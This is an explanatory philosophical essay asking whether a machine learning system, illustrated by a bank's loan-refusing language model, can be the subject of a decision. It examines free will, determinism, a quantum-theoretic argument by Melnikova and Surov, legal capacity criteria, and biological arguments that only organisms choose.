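# Can a machine learning system be the subject of a decision?

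## What it means to be the subject of a decision

The subject of a decision is the one who makes it, rather than something through which the result merely comes about. Christian List (2024) notes in *Can AI systems have free will?* that AI systems now make or take part in decisions in medicine, courts and banking that only people used to make. Philosophers and physicists disagree over whether such a system can ever be the subject of a decision. For example, a bank might feed loan applications to a language model, a program that generates text roughly a word at a time. If the model outputs the recommendation "refuse" for one applicant, an employee copies it into the file, and the applicant gets a letter, who made the decision?

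Someone who says that a model refused an application may mean only that the model produced an output that had consequences. They may mean that the model chose, so that it could have either approved or refused the application and settled on refusing. Or they may mean that the model is answerable for the refusal, and that the applicant would be right to blame it. In ordinary life, one of these claims can be true without the others. A sleepwalker who breaks a lamp has caused the damage without choosing to, and List points out that judges treat such accidental harm differently from a premeditated crime. A four-year-old can choose the red cup, though people hold her accountable for very little. A bank can be liable for a clerk's error that none of its directors chose.

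In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, considered whether a credit score can itself be a decision. SCHUFA, a German agency, computes the probability that a person will meet future payments and passes the figure to lenders. EU data protection law restricts decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly, and the parties disputed whether the score was such a decision or only an input to the lender's. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, the judges relied on the referring German court's description, in which lenders draw "strongly" on the score and a poor one leads to refusal in almost every case. They held that, where this is so, producing the score already counts as automated decision-making. We can infer little about choice from the ruling,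 because the judges asked how much the score influenced the outcome, and a score can do that without the system having weighed one option against another.

### Free agency

Free agency, which most philosophers call "free will", is the capacity to choose between alternatives and to control the action that follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) describes it as a significant kind of control over one's actions and names the two features that accounts of it most often cite, that the agent could have done otherwise and that she is the source of what she does. Both seem to matter, since a tossed coin can land either way but has no control over which, and a person with an irresistible compulsion may be the source of her movements without having any alternative to them.

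Philosophers dispute what "could have done otherwise" means, and the answer matters a lot for machines. On a conditional reading, a person could have done otherwise if she would have done otherwise had she chosen to. A categorical reading is stricter and requires that she could have chosen otherwise with everything up to that moment held fixed, including her character, her reasons and the state of her brain. The encyclopedia's test case is Luke, whose agoraphobia makes it impossible for him even to choose to go outside. It may well be true that Luke would go out if he chose to, but he is plainly not free to go, so the conditional reading seems too loose. Defenders of a looser standard, including David Lewis, reply that the categorical reading is stricter than freedom requires.

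Being answerable for a decision is a further matter from making it. Most writing on free will is concerned with answerability in the sense of accountability. An accountable agent deserves blame for doing wrong and praise for doing more than others could reasonably expect of her. Blame seems unfair unless the action was up to the agent, so free agency usually counts as a condition of accountability, though it may not be sufficient. Frank Martela of Aalto University is among those who say that the model chose. The university's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports that he examined two agents built on language models and found that they had goal-directed agency, genuine choices and control over their actions, which are also the conditions List sets. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List, objects that this kind of framework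 conflates functional autonomy with responsibility. Whether or not that objection is right, a reader can accept that a system chose and still doubt that anyone could sensibly blame it.

Being the subject of a decision is also different from being conscious or deserving moral concern. A newborn feels pain and deserves protection long before she decides anything of consequence, and on List's definition a system could choose freely without feeling anything. Some critics of List do link decision to consciousness, arguing that beliefs and desires get their content from experience, so an agent without experience would have nothing definite to choose between. *Subjectness of Intelligence* (Surov and Melnikova, 2024) bases its definitions of decision and meaning on the same physical distinction, and by its account ordinary computers lack both. These links need their own defence, and someone who is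 undecided about machine experience, or thinks it unlikely, can still ask who refused the loan.

### How a language model produces a word

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that turns an input into an output; long division is a familiar one. Classical computation is the rule-governed processing of ordinary bits, each of them 0 or 1, in which program, input and stored state together fix the output. The bank's model runs on a computer of this kind. Its stored state consists mostly of parameters, often billions of numbers, and for each next word the program combines them with the text so far to compute a score for every word in its vocabulary. (Real systems work with fragments of words, which makes no difference here.)

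Suppose that only three words are possible for the recommendation, and that "approve" scores 2, "refuse" 1 and "defer" 0. The program turns each score into a probability by raising the constant *e*, about 2.718, to the power of the score and dividing by the total for all three words, 11.107. It then lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draws a random number in that interval and outputs the word whose segment contains the number.

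| Next word | Score | *e* to that power | Probability | Draws that select it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| approve | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 0 to 0.665 |
| refuse | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 0.665 to 0.910 |
| defer | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 0.910 to 1 |

A draw of 0.70 selects "refuse", even though "approve" was well over twice as probable.

The draw normally comes from another algorithm, which computes pseudo-random numbers from a starting value, the seed. The numbers look random, but they recur when someone reuses the seed. A toy generator might multiply the current number by 21, add 7, keep the last two digits and read them as hundredths. From the seed 3 it yields 0.70, then 0.77, 0.24 and 0.11, and after a hundred steps it returns to the seed. Generators in real use have much longer cycles and pass demanding statistical tests, but they work on the same principle. Running the loan application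 again with the seed 3 gives "refuse" every time, provided that the software and hardware carry out the arithmetic in the same way. With the seed 5 the first draw is 0.12, and the applicant gets her loan.

So the probability of 0.245 describes how often "refuse" would come up over many different seeds, not any indeterminacy in the machine on the day. The bank could skip the draw and always take the highest-scoring word. It could also change the temperature, a number by which the program divides the scores before converting them to probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the three scores become 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the same draw of 0.70 now selects "approve". The decision about the applicant can therefore depend on the seed and the temperature, neither of which has anything to do with her finances.

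Training, the procedure that sets the parameters, is also an algorithm. The training program takes a stretch of existing text, has the model compute probabilities for the next word, and compares them with the word that actually follows. If that word is "refuse", the program changes the parameters slightly to push the score of "refuse" up and the scores of "approve" and "defer" down. The push on each score is proportional to the error in its probability. "Refuse" had a probability of 0.245, so its push is 0.755 upward, while "approve" and "defer" are pushed down by their full probabilities, 0.665 and 0.090. After a very large number of these corrections, the parameters encode statistical patterns from the text. Later rounds of training adjust them further according to ratings of whole answers. If the model's recommendations follow a rule such as "refuse applicants with two missed payments",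 the rule came from training, and nobody need have written it. This is part of the reason people find it natural to speak of the model's own judgment.

### Determinism and three responses to it

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. Nobody can tell whether it is true by studying the bank's computer, since a program may be perfectly repeatable in a world where other things happen by chance. If it is true, a human loan officer is in much the same position as the model with seed 3, because the past and the laws fix her verdict too. Whether that would make her unfree is a separate question. *Existence of Free Will*, a textbook chapter from Open Education Alberta, points out that free will does not require an open future merely by definition, and that anyone who thinks it does needs a further argument.

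Compatibilists hold that free agency can exist even if determinism is true, because what matters is how an action comes about. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, an early defender of the idea, held that actions are up to us when they come about through our own choices and not through outside compulsion. This view seems to leave open the possibility of free agency in machines. Even if the seed, the parameters and the application fix the word "refuse" as a model's output, we still have to ask whether the model has anything that deserves to be called a goal, a reason or control. List takes this approach and cites a survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists. Their answers concerned human freedom, however, and many of them may think that today's programs lack free agency for other reasons.

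Libertarianism about free will holds that free agency exists and requires that nothing earlier determine some of our choices. Its case against compatibilism often begins with the Consequence Argument, which Carl Ginet and Peter van Inwagen developed. They argue that if determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and the remote past, and since neither of those is up to us, our acts are not up to us either. The bank's model seems to fail the libertarian requirement. With its parameters, input, settings and seed fixed, it can produce only one word, so it could not have done otherwise in the categorical sense, whether or not the loan officer could have.

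Free-will sceptics deny that anyone has the kind of free agency needed to deserve praise or blame. In *Free will*, Galen Strawson (2011) sets out an argument that nothing can be truly morally responsible, but adds that the experience of choosing convinces many people that they are responsible, and that no philosophical argument changes this conviction. On the sceptics' view, neither a model that refuses a loan nor a loan officer who does the same deserves blame, so a sceptic who wants to distinguish them needs a basis other than desert.

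### Two kinds of uncertainty

A compatibilist can mostly ignore physics at this point, but anyone who thinks a decision requires an open future has to consider it, because people call an outcome "uncertain" in two different situations.

Classical uncertainty is ignorance of something already fixed. For example, a closed box contains a ball that is either black or white. A person who has not looked inside may give each colour a probability of one half, but the ball already has its colour, and opening the box only reveals it. Someone who had looked earlier would already know the colour.

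A half-silvered mirror lets through half of the light that strikes it and reflects the other half. Physicists can dim a lamp or laser until single photons, the smallest units of light, reach the mirror one at a time. Each photon then sets off either a detector behind the mirror or one to the side, about half the time each, even though all the photons were prepared identically. If ordinary mirrors bring the two paths together at a second half-silvered mirror, and the path lengths are right, every photon leaves by the same exit. Photons that had just taken one path or the other would leave by both exits equally often, so this result is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that a photon is like a ball, already on one path but unseen.

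Surov and Melnikova regard the photon's outcome as open in nature itself, so that before the detector clicks there is no fact for anyone to know. They call this quantum, or objective, uncertainty, and concede in a note that its objectivity is an assumption central to their work. Pilot-wave theory, which David Bohm developed, instead accounts for quantum experiments with hidden variables that fix every result in advance. It requires nonlocality, meaning that what happens in one place can depend directly on what happens far away.

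The draw of 0.70 is like the ball in the box. The applicant cannot predict it, and the bank's staff probably cannot either, but anyone who looks up the seed can calculate the word before it appears on the screen. Surov and Melnikova conclude from this that a classical program can remove ignorance but can never decide.

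## The argument that a classical algorithm cannot decide

Melnikova and Surov (2023) reached this conclusion in *Legal Status of Artificial Intelligence from Quantum-Theoretic Perspective* while trying to determine whether AI systems could hold rights and obligations of their own. Melnikova is a legal adviser at ITMO University in Saint Petersburg, and Surov is a researcher and teacher there. Saudi Arabia had given citizenship to a robot called Sophia, Japan had granted residency to a chatbot, and legal scholars disagreed on the question. Melnikova and Surov thought the disagreement came down to ethical commitments that nobody can prove or disprove, so they looked to physics for a firmer basis. *Subjectness of Intelligence* extended the analysis a year later.

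The argument applies to a program however capable it is. A few lines of code that add two numbers do not decide what the sum will be. A chatbot takes far more steps, but each step still follows from the ones before. Melnikova and Surov see no point at which extra steps could turn calculation into choice. If they are right, a model that assesses loan applications better than any human officer still does not decide whether to approve them.

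### The five definitions

The definitions begin with classical uncertainty, which is an observer's ignorance about an existing state of nature. Suppose that the ball in the closed box is light if it is white and heavy if it is black. A colour-blind person can then find out its colour by dropping it into water, because a white ball floats and a black one sinks. Archimedes' law works here as a kind of natural algorithm that turns a colour she cannot see into a position she can, without changing the ball. Melnikova and Surov think that removing classical uncertainty always means copying information in this way, whether a law of nature, a word-counting program or a search engine does the copying. Another of their examples is the date of the next solar eclipse. The present motions of the earth and moon already fix that date, so an astronomer who calculates it is only finding it out.

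Their second definition is of quantum uncertainty, which concerns possible future states when no algorithm determines which will occur. Their examples are a friend's answer to an idea you have not yet put to her, the result of a future football match, and the sex of a child not yet conceived. *Quantum Cognitive Triad* (Surov, 2020), an earlier paper on modelling human choices, uses the length of an unfinished book. While the author is still writing, the book has no definite length for anyone to know. Once she finishes, it has a definite number of words, though she may not know the number until she counts them. A physicist who has run an experiment but not yet read the instrument is in the same position as the author who has finished but not counted.

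The everyday examples make the definition easy to grasp, but they depend on large assumptions. Someone who believes that brains and muscles work deterministically will say that the football score is as fixed as the eclipse, only much harder to calculate. The definition specifies what would make the friend's answer open, but it gives no reason to think that the answer is open, so the argument needs a separate premise for that.

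Under the third definition, a decision is the resolution of an objective, meaning quantum, uncertainty, and behaviour is the set of such decisions by one individual. In support, Melnikova and Surov ask why nobody calls a stone on the road lazy. The laws of physics determine where the stone lies, so it does not keep deciding to rest, and if it causes an accident, people look for a responsible human. They infer that "decide" and "behave", as ordinarily used, already imply alternatives and somebody who deliberately chooses among them. A computer whose program, input and stored state fix its output has no alternatives either, so in their view it does not decide.

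I think the stone example would not persuade a compatibilist, because a stone lacks much more than alternatives. It has no goals, registers nothing about the road, and would lie there whatever anyone said to it. Any of these might explain why we do not call it lazy. A better test would be something that resembles a person in all these respects and differs only in being deterministic, but people's intuitions about that case vary much more.

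The definition also excludes much human conduct. Melnikova and Surov say that an action is not a decision if a plan, a law or a norm of conduct predetermines it. By that standard, a loan officer who refuses every applicant with two missed payments because the bank's rule requires it is not deciding any more than the model is. Melnikova and Surov accept that people spend much of their time computing in this sense, and they count memory, pattern recognition and rational logic as computation. The definition is harder to accept when an officer studies a difficult case until her reasons leave only one acceptable verdict. She seems to be deciding as fully as anyone can, yet if those reasons really fix the verdict, the definition counts her as calculating.

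By the fourth definition, the subject of an objective uncertainty is whoever makes the corresponding decision and so turns one of the possible futures into reality. Subjectness in this sense is always relative to a particular decision, unlike a driving licence, which a person carries from one car to the next. For example, a president may be the subject of a transport minister's appointment, while the captain and crew are the subjects of the presidential aircraft's flight. Melnikova and Surov argue that if subjectness were a general property of persons, several people could claim it over the same decision, and their responsibilities would conflict.

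In the loan case, this means asking who settled the particular refusal. On this view, the model did not. The employee who copied "refuse" into the file may not have settled it either, if she was following instructions. Somebody decided to buy the model and rely on it, but that was an earlier decision about something else. So the refusal may have had no subject, though several people can be answerable for it because of their earlier decisions.

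The fifth definition concerns affective meaning, the significance that someone who must choose feels in a situation. Melnikova and Surov define it as a subject's experience, which encodes the value she gives to all the available information for resolving the uncertainty. On their account, emotions are states of an open uncertainty as its subject experiences them. A woman hesitating over a job offer may feel both drawn to it and afraid of it, and these feelings sum up how what she knows about the job bears on whether to accept it. Without an open uncertainty there is no subject, so nothing can have affective meaning.

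They use this to explain "meaningful human control", a phrase common in debates about autonomous weapons and vehicles for the requirement that people remain genuinely in charge. Control in their sense requires open alternatives, and whoever chooses between them must experience what they mean, so all control is meaningful to whoever exercises it. A thermostat controls a room's temperature only in the engineer's sense. The step from openness to feeling is the boldest of the five, and the law article offers little support for it beyond citing other papers by Surov. Someone could agree that a decision requires an open future and still doubt that making one must feel like anything.

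### Measuring the freedom of a choice

If freedom depends on the kind of uncertainty, a measure of freedom has to distinguish a photon at a half-silvered mirror from a ball in a box, even when the probabilities are the same. *Subjectness of Intelligence* uses a quantity called coherence to do this.

The simplest quantum system is a qubit, which has two possible measurement outcomes, 0 and 1. Its state assigns each outcome an amplitude, a complex number with a size and a direction, or phase. Under the Born rule, the probability of each outcome is the square of its amplitude's size. In an equal superposition, both amplitudes have a size of about 0.707, so each outcome has a probability of 0.5. An even mixture has the same probabilities, but each system in it is definitely 0 or definitely 1. Half of a large batch are of each kind, and nobody knows which kind the next one will be.

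Physicists write both cases as a density matrix, a two-by-two table of numbers. The diagonal from top left to bottom right holds the probabilities of 0 and 1. The other two entries show whether the alternatives have a definite phase relation. In the even mixture they do not, so these entries are 0. In the equal superposition they do, and each entry is 0.707 times 0.707, or 0.5.

Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, depends only on the probabilities. It is the sum of each probability multiplied by its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed. For two outcomes with a probability of 0.5 each, it is one bit, so the mixture and the superposition have the same entropy.

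The even mixture and the equal superposition differ in coherence. Surov pictures the states of a qubit with the Bloch sphere, whose north and south poles represent the states that are certainly 0 and certainly 1. The straight line between the poles contains all the classical cases, with the even mixture at its midpoint, while the equal superposition lies on the equator. A state's coherence is its distance from that line. If the sphere has a radius of 1, this distance is twice the size of either off-diagonal entry.

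| State | Density matrix, row by row | Entropy in bits | Coherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certain 0 | 1, 0 / 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Even mixture | 0.5, 0 / 0, 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal superposition | 0.5, 0.5 / 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Superposition with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9, 0.3 / 0.3, 0.1 | 0.469 | 0.6 |

The experiment with two half-silvered mirrors shows the difference, because the photons can all leave by the same exit only if each one is in a superposition of the two paths.

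Danko Georgiev had earlier proposed Shannon entropy as a measure of free will. *Subjectness of Intelligence* rejects the proposal because entropy is the same whether the probabilities have a classical or a quantum origin, so ignorance of an outcome would count as some degree of free will. For example, the probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 in the bank's model have an entropy of about 1.2 bits, although the seed had fixed the word. Coherence is zero in every such case. But Georgiev devised his measure for quantum events in the brain, so he need not attribute any freedom to the bank's model. He would have to exclude it on separate grounds, whereas coherence is supposed to exclude it by itself.

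The coherence measure is imperfect, because an uncertainty can have zero coherence and still be quantum. Physicists can prepare two photons in an entangled state, in which the pair has a definite joint state but neither photon has one of its own. The density matrix of one of these photons can be exactly that of the even mixture, with a coherence of zero. On the paper's reading of quantum theory, nothing determines the outcome of measuring this photon, so its uncertainty is quantum by the paper's second definition. One could reply that the measure should apply to the whole pair, which is coherent, but then anyone using it has to know which larger system to consider.

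### The argument in five premises

The definitions and the claims about physics that go with them yield the following premises.

1. The outcomes of quantum events are objectively open until they occur.
2. A subject settles them.
3. Human decisions settle outcomes of this kind.
4. Classical computers never settle outcomes of this kind.
5. Only the settling of such an outcome is a decision.

The conclusion about machines follows from premises 4 and 5 alone. No classical computer ever settles an open quantum outcome, so the bank's model does not settle one when it outputs "refuse". Only settling such an outcome is a decision, so the output is not a decision. Since the subject of a decision is whoever makes it, the model is not the subject of one.

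Premises 1 to 3 serve to show that human beings can decide. If premise 1 is false and every quantum outcome is fixed in advance, the loan officer does not decide any more than the model does, because nothing is open for anyone to settle. If premise 2 is false, nobody settles open outcomes, whether they occur in her brain or in a detector. If premise 3 is false, photons may settle open outcomes while her verdicts depend on ordinary chemistry that leaves nothing open. In all three cases, neither the officer nor the model decides, so a critic who wants to show that a program can decide has to attack premise 4 or premise 5.

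The two articles defend premise 1 with different degrees of confidence. The law article by Melnikova and Surov states without qualification that quantum uncertainty does not come from ignorance of hidden parameters. The notes to *Subjectness of Intelligence* are more careful. They cite physicists who treat irreducible randomness as fundamental, but they also acknowledge the pilot-wave alternative and point out that simple mechanical devices with uncontrollable hidden parameters can simulate quantum uncertainty. *Subjectness of Intelligence* therefore classes the openness of quantum outcomes as an assumption. Its abstract describes the dispute over the subjectness of intelligence and the dispute over quantum randomness as two sides of one ethical dilemma, which is hard to reconcile with the law article's claim that its conclusions make no appeal to norms or preferences.

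Melnikova and Surov's case for human freedom is partly ethical. They warn that rejecting free will would remove the basis for ideas of virtue, justice and progress, and would undermine legal systems that assume an offender could have done otherwise. Quantum theory appeals to them because it lets them keep both natural science and ordinary morality. The consequences they warn of may be a good reason to examine the case against free will carefully, but they are not evidence that outcomes in the brain are open.

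Premise 2 is also a matter of interpretation. *Субъектность ИИ с позиций квантовой когнитивистики* ("The subjectness of AI from the standpoint of quantum cognitive science"), a Russian abstract for an October 2023 talk, says that acts of free choice resolve quantum uncertainty. It attributes this to the interpretation of quantum theory that researchers use when they model cognition and behaviour. The Born rule gives only probabilities and does not involve a chooser. The law article argues that no algorithm can resolve an objective uncertainty, so something non-algorithmic must resolve it, and that something is the subject. This overlooks the possibility that nothing resolves the uncertainty and one outcome merely occurs, in which case it is doubtful whether anyone controls the outcome.

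Work that applies the mathematics of quantum theory to human choices can be cited in support of premise 3. Surov represents a person facing a yes-or-no choice as a qubit, and tests his model on data from experiments in which people decided whether to gamble a second time. He conjectures that the circumstances of a human decision fit into the same two-dimensional space as those of an electron. He also treats the person as a black box whose inner workings may remain unknown. A good fit would therefore show that quantum probability describes people's choices well, but leave open whether their brains hold physical quantum states. Premise 3 requires that brains hold such states, or at least depend on quantum outcomes in some other way.

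Extending an argument of Georgiev's, a note to *Subjectness of Intelligence* estimates that the synapses in an average person's cortex generate new information at 96 terabytes per second. The note acknowledges that this assumes the chemical uncertainties at the synapses are purely quantum. That assumption is a large part of what a sceptic about premise 3 would dispute, so the estimate cannot help to persuade her.

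Premise 4 seems to follow from the description of a classical computer, provided that the pseudo-random numbers come from a seed and that we ignore stray errors from cosmic rays and radioactive decay, as a footnote in the law article does. Premise 5 restates the third definition. It rests on the ordinary use of words like "decide", which the example of the stone is meant to bring out. Anyone who thinks a deterministic process can amount to a choice will reject premise 5 however the physics turns out.

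### A computer with a quantum chip

The conclusion does not apply to every machine. The bank could replace its pseudo-random generator with a chip that measures single photons, and use the results to choose the model's next word. A draw of 0.70 would still select "refuse", but no seed would have fixed the draw in advance. Melnikova and Surov accept that one such component is enough to change the conclusion. By their definitions, the machine now resolves an objective uncertainty, so a real decision takes place and new information comes into the world. This does not depend on the speed for which engineers usually want quantum computers.

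By their fourth definition, a decision needs a subject, and the only reasonable candidate they can find is an elementary particle inside the chip. *Subjectness of Intelligence* uses the term "proto-subjectness" for a rudimentary form of being a subject at this level. In the law article's example, someone puts a yes-or-no question to an atom, with one measurement result standing for yes and the other for no. The result depends on the local magnetic field, the only circumstance the atom can recognise, and not on the question. Likewise, whatever a photon settles in the bank's chip has nothing to do with the applicant's missed payments.

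Melnikova and Surov compare this to letting an infant sit at the controls of an aircraft. The infant can push buttons creatively, but it does not understand what they do, and nobody would hold it responsible for a crash. Investigators would blame the parents who lost sight of it, the crew who should have kept passengers out of the cockpit, or the people who wrote poor safety instructions. They say a particle's understanding of its situation is incomparably lower than an infant's, so responsibility for what a quantum machine does passes to its designers and supervisors, as it would with a classical machine.

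The exception shows that the definition of a decision has little to do with what people usually care about in one. With the photon chip, the bank's model would use the same parameters and refuse the same kind of applicant about 24.5% of the time. No one could tell from its recommendations which generator it used, yet only the version with the photon chip would contain decisions. The paper concedes that resolving a quantum uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for legal capacity, and that judging responsibility also requires looking at how meaningful the conduct is, which goes beyond its definitions. This further ingredient, an understanding of the situation, plausibly accounts for most of the difference between the loan officer and the photon.

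They also need to explain why the subject is the particle in the chip's case but the person in the officer's. If open outcomes occur in the officer's synapses, they also involve particles, and by the same reasoning each particle might be the subject of its own event. They reply in part that elementary systems cannot represent a situation described in natural language as people can. A note in *Subjectness of Intelligence* suggests that particles may be less elementary than physicists believe, since one model of interference gives the electron an internal structure as complex as a radio's. But that model comes from pilot-wave theory, which is deterministic, so anyone who adopts it has to give up premise 1.

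Future quantum machines might represent whole traffic situations in their qubits, and Melnikova and Surov expect courts to find such machines much harder to assess. Judges normally talk to a person to find out whether she understood what she was doing. If a quantum machine had an ordinary language model as its classical part, a judge could have a convincing conversation with that model without examining the part that resolved the uncertainty. For now, Melnikova and Surov recommend avoiding words such as "decision-making" and "behaviour" for both classical and quantum AI, even though their own definitions allow the quantum kind to decide.

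### Legal capacity and the smart home

Legal capacity is the ability to hold rights and obligations and to exercise them by one's own conduct. Adults normally have it, though a court may find that someone with a severe mental illness does not. Melnikova and Surov use three criteria, citing guidelines on assessing capacity from Ontario, Canada. Understanding is the ability to grasp and retain facts. Appreciation is the ability to attach personal meaning to those facts, and courts judge it by whether a person can argue rationally and realistically about her decisions. Autonomy is the ability to make individual and independent decisions.

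They apply these criteria to an electronic home system for people with dementia, who might turn on the stove and then go to bed. The system analyses sound, video and other sensor data and turns the stove off. It meets the criterion of understanding because it collects and stores information, but not the criterion of autonomy, because an algorithm prescribes what it does. It arguably meets the criterion of appreciation, since analysing the data looks like rational reasoning, but whether a hot stove has any personal meaning for the system depends on how the person judging it defines meaning.

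The answer matters because legal traditions weigh the criteria differently. According to Melnikova and Surov, common law, the tradition of England, the United States and India, relies mainly on understanding and appreciation. Civil law, the tradition of continental Europe, Latin America, Russia and China, also requires autonomy. So a common-law judge could find that the smart home has legal capacity, while a civil-law judge would probably find that it does not. Melnikova and Surov estimate that about a third of the world's population lives in common-law countries, and they worry that the disagreement would hinder international cooperation.

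Their definitions are meant to remove it. The table compares judgments of the smart home, made in the usual way, with their judgments of classical AI in general.

| Criterion | Smart home, judged in the usual way | Any classical AI, by their definitions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding | Yes | Yes |
| Appreciation | Arguable | No, with a reservation |
| Autonomy | No | No |

Classical AI lacks autonomy because it never resolves an objective uncertainty. By the fifth definition, personal meaning also requires such an uncertainty, so classical AI lacks appreciation too. However, courts test appreciation through rational argument, and Melnikova and Surov admit that a conversational AI could pass that test. They still conclude that both traditions must deny legal capacity to classical AI, civil law on two grounds and common law on one.

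The agreement depends heavily on the fifth definition. The paper describes autonomy and appreciation, once redefined, as essentially identical, so common-law courts would be adopting the civil-law requirement under another name. A judge who kept to the existing test of rational argument would have no reason to adopt that requirement, and the original disagreement would return. It would probably be sharper, because today's language models produce arguments far more fluently than a smart home does. The paper does say that its conclusions are very general and would need working out for each country's law.

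Melnikova and Surov conclude that classical AI cannot create what writers on technology call responsibility gaps, cases in which a machine does harm and nobody seems to be properly answerable for it. They say that people who deal with a complex and unpredictable machine tend to see it as an agent, and that this illusion tempts them to deny responsibility for what it does. In their view, the machine is no more a subject than a pencil, a saw or an excavator, and anyone who treats it as one ought, for consistency, to sue a robber's car instead of the robber. The comparison is unfair to those who see a relevant difference between a car and a system that compares applications and gives reasons. But the conclusion does not depend on quantum theory, since a bank can be liable for a clerk's error whether or not the clerk was free. The refused applicant could complain against the bank, or perhaps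 the model's developer, without first establishing whether the model had decided anything.

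## The argument that living things decide and programs only calculate

Melnikova and Surov's argument depends on a disputed reading of quantum theory, but other writers have reasons that don't involve quantum physics for denying that programs decide. Some start from biology and point out that organisms build and maintain themselves and have needs. Others contrast calculation with judgement, or hold that a machine whose output is fixed has nothing to choose.

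### Uses that nobody can list in advance

Most people could stop a leak in a ceiling with a cork, a rag soaked in wax and some tape, though nobody made them for that purpose. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, base an argument against machine agency on this kind of improvisation. They use "affordances", a term from the psychologist James Gibson, for the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to an agent with goals. For example, a step is an opportunity to climb, and a locked door is an obstacle to someone who wants to get in.

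Roli and colleagues' main example is an engine block. Its maker meant it to drive a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a rack for wine bottles or a tool for cracking coconuts on its corners. They argue that nobody can list all its uses in advance. The list is indefinite, though perhaps not infinite, because it depends on goals and situations that have not yet come up. They add that nobody can deduce one use from another, since a coconut cracker needs sharp corners that a paperweight does not.

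Roli and colleagues argue that an algorithm works within an ontology, meaning the set of objects, properties and operations that its designers define. It can combine these in a huge number of ways but cannot go beyond them. A planning program could work out that an engine block will open a coconut if its ontology includes the block's hard, sharp corners, a rule that breakable things break against such corners, and the fact that coconuts are breakable. If any of these is missing, the program cannot find the solution. A robot that can explore has the same problem. It might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp, but it could not determine that these properties matter and that the block's having moved to the left does not. If the solution takes several such steps, and none of them looks like progress until the last, the robot can find it only by luck. Roli and colleagues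 conclude that only organisms can exploit new affordances, and that some of what organisms do is therefore not computable.

The uses of an engine block may well be impossible to list in advance, but that does not mean no program can find them. The phrase "crack open coconuts" has 19 characters, counting spaces. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 1.6 billion billion billion strings of that length, and a very simple program could print them all, given enough time. They would include every use describable in 19 characters, even those nobody had thought of. The programmer would not have to define coconuts, corners or breaking, so a fixed ontology need not leave any use out. But almost all of the output would be gibberish, and the program would have no way to pick out the strings worth reading.

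The real difficulty is therefore selection, and here language models differ from the planning program. Training makes some strings far more probable than others, so a model asked about engine blocks will suggest uses that no designer entered. Roli and colleagues anticipate part of this reply, saying that a learning program finds correlations only among variables defined by somebody's model of the data, and improves only by a standard its designers have chosen. This fairly describes how training starts, but we can infer little from it about how far the results can go, because when the variables are words, they cover anything people can write about.

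The step to non-computability is weaker. A finite record could contain everything an organism does in its life, and a program could in principle replay any such record. Nobody could write that program beforehand, but this is a limit on foresight, not on computation. Roli and colleagues appeal to the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no formal model captures everything a living system can do. They also accept that modellers can always extend a model to cover behaviour it missed, and say only that this process would never end.

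Attempts to evolve artificial life give better support to the argument made by Roli and colleagues. In Avida, a computer simulation, digital "organisms" take in nutrients, reproduce and evolve, and some come to live off others. Roli and colleagues say that none has ever fed on anything that the set-up had not already made a potential food, and that such simulations always stop becoming more complex at some point. Their theory predicts this, but we would also expect it if the simulated worlds were simply too poor, since a real bacterium with only a handful of possible foods would soon run out of discoveries too. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to give the digital organisms surroundings about as rich as a pond.

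### Bodies that make themselves

Roli and colleagues also claim that an AI system's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, with no contribution from what they call the "historicity" of internal organisation. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* replies that language models have plenty of this history in their trained weights and in the text they are working on. The commenter is right about the outputs, since the bank's model would give a different recommendation on the same application if it had been trained differently. But the commenter takes "historicity" to be an obscure word for memory, and Roli and colleagues mean something narrower.

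In Roli and colleagues' account, an organism's parts produce and maintain one another. A cell's enzymes, for example, speed up the reactions that keep the cell going, and the cell makes the enzymes. Biologists call this organisational closure, and a system that has it a "Kantian whole", after Immanuel Kant's description of organisms. Such a system can fail, so things can be good or bad for it, and Roli and colleagues think that wanting begins here. Nothing, in their view, matters to an algorithm. They say a system chooses if it selects among the behaviours open to it in a way that depends partly on its own organisation. This requires no awareness or nervous system, so they count bacteria as making choices.

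*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) contrasts organisms with algorithms. Organisms make themselves, and so can set their own goals. Their physical and symbolic sides are inseparable, whereas engineers keep software as separate from hardware as they can. Organisms also live in a "large world" of scarce, ambiguous and misleading information, while an algorithm has a small world in which everything is already well defined. Jaeger accepts that a program can have a purpose and even some autonomy, meaning that it can select among tasks without direct human help. But he insists that its goals always come from outside, so if it acts at all, it acts on somebody's behalf. He thinks the chance of a language model ever having real agency is almost infinitesimal, and predicts that general intelligence, if anyone creates it, will come out of a biological laboratory.

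Acting on somebody's behalf does not prevent a person from deciding. The loan officer works with the bank's objectives, rules and data, and we still say that she decides. Jaeger can answer that she also has her own goals, starting with staying alive, and that she could refuse the work. That seems right, but then the question is whether a system can have its own goals, including any it acquires in training, and saying that it acts "on behalf of" someone does not settle this.

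Farnsworth (2017), in *Can a Robot Have Free Will?*, also requires organisational closure. A biologist at Queen's University Belfast, he tries to define it precisely by borrowing from the chemistry of life's origins. A set of reactions is autocatalytic if molecules in the set speed up all its reactions, and if the reactions can build every molecule in the set from freely available food molecules. Suppose the food consists of two molecules, A and B, which can join into the chains AB and BA. If AB speeds up the making of BA, and BA speeds up the making of AB, the two reactions form an autocatalytic set. Only A and B have to come from outside. A Mars rover, by contrast, needs people to gather its materials, assemble it and program its goals. Farnsworth says the rover and its design team together seem to meet the condition, but the rover alone is an extension of its makers, like a very sophisticated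 hammer.

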